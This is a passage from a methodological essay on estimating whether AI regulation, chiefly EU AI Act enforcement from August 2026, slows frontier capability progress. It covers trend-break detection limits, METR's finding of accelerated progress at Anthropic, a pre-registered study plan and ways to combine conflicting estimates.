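Collecting more data after a rule takes effect does not reduce the error in the trend estimated from before it. With two years of earlier data, a researcher could not reliably detect a slowdown of less than about 13%, even with unlimited later data and independent errors. Adding older data helps only if the pace of progress was the same then. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, only 16 months after the pace nearly doubled. With 16 months of earlier data, the smallest slowdown a researcher could reliably detect is about 24%.

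A longer wait also makes the counterfactual less believable. The 7% figure assumes that nothing except the rule changed the pace of progress over the three years.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The pace may have changed again in late 2025. In an 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR found that scores on the company's in-house version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

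October 2025 was two months after the EU's obligations began and a month after California's governor signed SB 53. An interrupted time series using either date would suggest that the law had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace. METR instead attributed the current acceleration mostly to AI's help with research, perhaps 80% of it, though with substantial uncertainty. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR lacked decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about that role.

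*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier progress was comparatively slow, which makes its acceleration look larger. A researcher who used Anthropic's old trend as the counterfactual for the whole industry would therefore set the counterfactual too low and could miss a slowdown elsewhere.

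The Anthropic data also show that a change in level can be hard to separate from a change in slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, with no change in pace. That explanation fails once unreleased models are included. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a factor of 1.9 gives 28.5 points a year and a factor of 1.63 gives about 24.5. For a rule adopted today, the two counterfactuals would be about 4 points apart after one year.

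nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a different explanation for the acceleration. The frontier's speed-up in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, whose reasoning models overtook everyone else's, while Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. Anthropic may therefore have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later.

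The trend to expect without the rule depends on which explanation is right. A late boost from reinforcement learning would probably leave Anthropic progressing at a new, steady pace, whereas help from AI could keep increasing its pace as the models improve. If its pace levelled off after a new rule, the first explanation would suggest that the rule had no effect, and the second that it had prevented further acceleration.

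### Two trends in pretraining loss

The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss is even sharper. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's published figures, leaving out an internal model, and found that loss fell 7.1 times as fast after the bend, in February 2026. Suppose a worldwide rule took effect in January 2027 and loss then fell by 0.078 a year. That would be half the recent rate but about 3.5 times the earlier one, so the rule would seem to have halved the rate of progress or more than tripled it, depending on which trend was extrapolated.

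Knowing what caused the break would help decide which rate to use. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, the earlier rate was unusually slow and the recent one unusually fast. Loss would fall more slowly once OpenAI had caught up, and a rule that took effect at that moment would be wrongly blamed for the slowdown.

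Other measures of OpenAI's progress do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a METR research note of 5 December. In the note, METR hypothesizes that the measures diverge because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which affects capability scores but not loss. Until someone tests this, a researcher who finds a change in only one of these measures should be slow to attribute it to a rule.

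### How AI-assisted research could hide a slowdown

If AI speeds up research while a rule slows it down, the trend shows only the net result. Suppose that without the rule, progress would run at 15.5 points a year for one year and then double to 31 because of AI's help. The rule delays everything by three months, including the doubling.

| Two years after the rule | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Old trend extended | 31.0 |
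| Actual progress with the rule | 38.8 |
| Progress without the rule | 46.5 |

The rule has cost 7.8 points, but the interrupted time series finds a gain of 7.8.

The delay could also grow beyond three months, because more capable models do more research, which leads to even more capable models (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). A rule that delays this year's models also delays the research they would have done on next year's.

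To estimate the rule's effect, a researcher would have to know how much AI was helping with research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this for Anthropic. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also become harder to find, Cotra puts the current figure for labour at about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Some Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as 12 in informal polls, but METR gave these little weight.

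Suppose a rule moves a tenth of a developer's researchers to compliance work. In Cotra's model, labour falls by 10%, so algorithms improve about 5% more slowly (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). If AI had been multiplying the researchers' labour by 10, a rise in that multiplier to 11.1 would cancel the loss. To detect the rule's effect, an analyst would have to measure AI's contribution to within about a tenth, and the estimates for Anthropic are far less precise than that. The developer's own records of who works on compliance would be better evidence of the lost labour, but converting that into lost progress would still require a model like Cotra's.

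## A worked study of the EU rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. If developers need about a year to plan, train and release a model, the first models planned since then will appear in the summer of 2027. Researchers can therefore still design a study of how this power affects capabilities before any results exist.

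### What regulators and developers have done

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the Commission's powers to demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a model's risks or withdraw it from the EU, and impose fines, including for false or incomplete answers. Detailed rules for the tests and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

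So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that in late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission asked these companies about copyright. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Some developers received no request because they were already in close talks with the Commission, so a company without one was not necessarily under less pressure.

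The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, about agents that hacked other organisations, raise the question of what the Act covers. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's reach. If they are right, much of a developer's internal work is exempt, and the Act is less able to slow it.

The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train each model. In March, larger developers were still hesitant to share information, including these summaries, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026). By 7 August many more had published one. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AIAL, 2026), from a research group at Trinity College Dublin, assessed 39 summaries and found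 that 20 were still missing. It graded 38 of the summaries, mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer named the websites it had collected text from, although the official template asks for them. The Commission has since contacted developers that had not published a summary, so the number missing has probably fallen.

The new summaries suggest that the prospect of fines changed what developers did. But writing a vague summary takes little research time, so the summaries are weak evidence of a slowdown. Partial compliance also reduces the average slowdown a study can find. If two thirds of developers comply and progress 3% more slowly as a result, while the rest carry on as before, the average slowdown is 2%.

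### The study plan

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Effect sought | The change in developers' yearly capability gains caused by the Commission's power to enforce the stricter duties for the most advanced models |
| Treatment date | 2 August 2026 |
| Main outcome | The ECI score of each developer's best public model, from one dated copy of the data |
| Other outcomes | Access delays in the EU; hiring of researchers and of compliance staff |
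| Comparison groups | Chinese developers; developers with a smaller share of their revenue in the EU; the frontier's own earlier trend |
| Observation periods | Releases until September 2027; hiring until November 2027; capabilities until August 2028 for a first result and August 2029 for the main one |
| Smallest effect worth finding | A 10% lower rate of progress, which adds up to a delay of 2.4 months over two years |
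| Result that would count against a slowdown of that size | A 90% confidence interval that lies entirely above −10% |

The plan covers only enforcement. The duties themselves had already applied for a year, so any burden they had placed on developers by then is part of the baseline. To allow for early responses by developers, the researcher should repeat the analysis without the data from April to July 2026. Bertuzzi's report suggests that the larger developers had done little to prepare before then, at least for the summaries.

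On 2 August, chatbots also had to start telling users that they are AI, and deepfakes had to carry labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These requirements, rather than the rules for general-purpose models, might delay a chatbot's European release, so the study should record the reason for each delay.

A voluntary slowdown would be a bigger problem, because a study could easily attribute its effect to the EU rules. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, after the agent incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. The plan should state that the main analysis will end on the date of any agreement to slow down, even if that leaves too little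 data for an answer.

Chinese developers are a possible but imperfect comparison group. The Act seems to have changed their behaviour less. AIAL found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. But that difference may not last, because the Commission's requests also went to companies in Asia. Chinese developers that learn from American models would also share some of any American slowdown. The other two comparisons have different weaknesses, because few developers publish their European revenue and the frontier's earlier trend has already changed at least once.

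The 10% in the plan is a judgement about what would matter to policymakers, but with two years of data on each side, the frontier trend would reliably reveal only a slowdown of about 30% or more. That implies a standard error of about 30/2.8 = 10.7%, so a 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 times that, or about 18%, in each direction. An estimate of zero in August 2029 would therefore rule out a slowdown of 20% but not one of 10%. Reporting it as "no significant effect" would make it sound like much stronger evidence than it is.

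### Checking the result

The researcher could first test the method with a false treatment date, pretending that enforcement began in January 2025 and using only data from August 2024 to July 2025, before any duties for general-purpose models started. A good comparison should show no effect. The comparison with Chinese developers might fail this test because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and a jump in Chinese scores would look like a slowdown among American developers. An equally large estimated effect in August 2026 would then be weak evidence that enforcement slowed progress.

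A second check uses an outcome that the rule should not affect, such as approvals of AI devices that read medical scans with their own specialised models. The Act's high-risk rules will not apply to these devices until August 2028. If approvals in the EU fell relative to American ones soon after August 2026, enforcement against model developers would probably not be the cause. The actual cause, perhaps a recession, might also explain a drop in European hiring of AI researchers.

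With so few developers, the researcher should also repeat the analysis, leaving out a different developer each time. Suppose that, relative to the comparison group, the yearly gains of six regulated developers change by −1, −1, 0, −2, +1 and −15 points. The average is −3, but without the last developer it is only −0.6. If that developer lost its chief scientist in the same year, the average of −3 may reflect that loss more than the effect of the Act.

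The last check asks how much the groups' trends would have to diverge to overturn the result. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed a way to answer this in 2023. Let δₜ be the part of the gap between the groups in year t that has nothing to do with the rule, measured relative to the reference year. The researcher assumes that

|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M × m

where m is the largest change in the gap from one year to the next before the rule, and M is a number the researcher chooses. Setting M to 0 means assuming parallel trends. With M = 1, the trends can diverge as fast after the rule as they ever did before it.

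Suppose the gap between American and Chinese developers' yearly gains never changed by more than 1 point from one year to the next before August 2026. The reference year is 2025–26, and the estimated effect is −3 points in both 2027–28 and 2028–29. With M = 1, the trends could have diverged by up to 2 points by 2027–28, so the true effect that year is between −5 and −1. By 2028–29 they could have diverged by up to 3 points, so the range is −6 to 0. These ranges leave out random error, which the full method includes.

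The researcher should report the value of M at which the range first includes zero. For 2027–28 that value is 1.5, so the slowdown could disappear if the trends diverged one and a half times as fast as before. That is quite possible in an industry where a new training method can double the pace of progress. Because capabilities respond slowly, the trends also have an extra year to drift apart before the rule can have any effect.

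### Publishing the plan first

A researcher who has already seen the data can, even without meaning to, choose the analysis that gives the expected answer. Three possible treatment dates, four outcomes, three comparison groups and two capability scales allow 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 analyses. If enforcement had no effect and each analysis used a valid two-sided test at the 5% level, each would still have a 2.5% chance of showing a significant slowdown. On average, 1.8 of the 72 would show a false slowdown, and about as many would show a false acceleration, which someone hoping to show that the Act helps could choose instead.

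Publishing a dated plan prevents this, because readers can see which analysis the researcher chose before seeing the results. Other analyses are still useful, but the researcher has to label them as additions. The plan also makes it harder to leave a disappointing result unpublished.

India offers an opportunity to do this for a whole law. Rules issued in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to prepare for the main duties of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which start in May 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, October 2026) includes a section on evaluating the Act econometrically. Specifying the evaluation before the duties start prevents anyone from adjusting the design to fit the results.

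It also leaves time to collect data that would be hard to reconstruct later, such as how many engineers each company employs before it starts preparing. The Indian Act places extra duties on companies that the government designates because of the amount or sensitivity of the data they hold. A study could compare these companies with those just below the threshold for designation. A researcher could define that second group now, whereas one who waited until 2028 could try several definitions and keep the one that gave the most striking result.

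A study of the EU's enforcement powers can no longer be planned entirely in advance. The first months of releases and the August count of training-data summaries are already public, so a researcher who has seen them can't use them as a fair test. But the capabilities of models not yet trained are still unknown. The plan should also cover events that may happen before 2029. For instance, if the Commission opens formal proceedings against one company, the study could report that company's results separately from then on.

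### Combining conflicting results

Suppose the study ends in August 2029 with the following results. The numbers are invented and show the effect on the rate of progress, so −4% means 4% slower.

| Design | Estimate | 95% interval | Most important weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier compared with its earlier trend | +5% | −16% to +26% | AI's growing help with research may hide a slowdown |
| American and European developers compared with Chinese ones | −4% | −28% to +20% | Chinese developers may have slowed too |
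| Developers with more EU revenue compared with those with less | −9% | −33% to +15% | Mistral has a large influence on the result |
| Calculation from research time lost to compliance | −1.5% | −2% to −1% | Omits every other way the rule could affect progress |

The last estimate comes from job advertisements and staff profiles, which suggest that compliance took up 2% to 4% of researchers' time. If progress is proportional to the square root of research labour, losing 3% of that labour slows progress by 1.5% (√0.97 ≈ 0.985).

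The simple average of the four estimates is −2.4%. The first estimate is probably too high, for a reason unrelated to the Act, and the average includes a quarter of its error. The average would be a good summary if all four estimates measured the same thing and their errors were equally likely to go in either direction.

Weighting the estimates by their precision, as researchers often do when they combine medical trials, is even worse here. The last design has such a narrow interval that it would get more than 99% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be −1.5%. Its interval is narrow only because it leaves out questions that are hard to answer, such as whether developers postponed projects or avoided useful training data.

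The designs also share errors. The first three all use ECI scores of public models, so a three-month delay in releasing finished models would look like the loss of an eighth of two years' progress. The second and third both rely heavily on the contrast between American and Chinese developers, so a change in American chip controls would affect both. Negative results from both are therefore not much more convincing than a negative result from one. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the two estimates reduces the standard error by only about 5%, compared with 29% if the errors were independent.

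It is better to correct each result for its known weaknesses and see what range remains. We can learn little from the first, because nobody knows how fast the frontier would have moved with AI's help but without enforcement. If Chinese developers lost up to half as much as the regulated ones because they had weaker models to learn from, the second result's estimate of 4% corresponds to a true loss of between 4% and 8%. If leaving out Mistral changes the third estimate from −9% to −3%, most of that estimate depends on one company. The fourth estimate is a loss of 1% to 2% from compliance work alone.

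A reasonable judgement from these results is that the rules slowed progress by 1% to 8%, or between a week and two months over two years. The lower end assumes that compliance work was the only cost and that enforcement had no benefits, and the upper end comes from the comparison with Chinese developers. This range is not a confidence interval. The second and third designs are so imprecise that they are also compatible with no slowdown or with one of more than 20%. By the rule in the plan, the study has not ruled out a 10% slowdown, even though the best guess is smaller.

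### Data that only developers and regulators hold

Better data could narrow this range more than another few years of public scores. The most useful data would be the date each model finished training. If those dates showed that half of the 4% loss in the second design came from longer waits before release, the estimated loss in development would be 2%, before any correction for spillovers. Scores for unreleased models would help in the same way.

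Records of compliance hours would replace the guess based on job advertisements. If researchers had spent 8% of their time on compliance, the fourth estimate and the lower end of the range would both rise from 1.5% to about 4%. If the company had hired extra people for the work and its researchers had carried on as before, the estimate would be close to zero. The records would have to separate work done for the EU rules from work that California's law or the company's own policies required anyway.

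A list of postponed and cancelled projects could reveal losses that hours and headcounts miss. A developer might spend little time on compliance but drop a promising training run because its lawyers were unsure about the data. The best evidence would be internal documents from the time of the decision, since a company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it afterwards. The researcher would also need to know what the staff and chips did instead, because progress hardly slowed if they moved to an equally good project.

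Each developer's revenue by region would improve the third design, although it would not add any developers to the sample.

The Commission can get some of this information, because the documentation that developers must keep for the AI Office includes a model's training compute and training time. But the Act allows the Commission to demand further information only to assess compliance, so it may not be able to demand data on cancelled projects or hours worked. The Commission also has an interest in showing that its law does little harm, just as developers have an interest in showing the opposite.

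Ideally, developers would give the records to independent researchers who had already published their plan, as Anthropic gave METR internal data for its study of AI-assisted research. The researchers could keep individual projects confidential and publish only totals. They would need several developers to take part, because the volunteers might be those that compliance had burdened the most, or the least. They would also need records from before August 2026, so developers would have to preserve them now, years before anyone can use them to estimate a slowdown.
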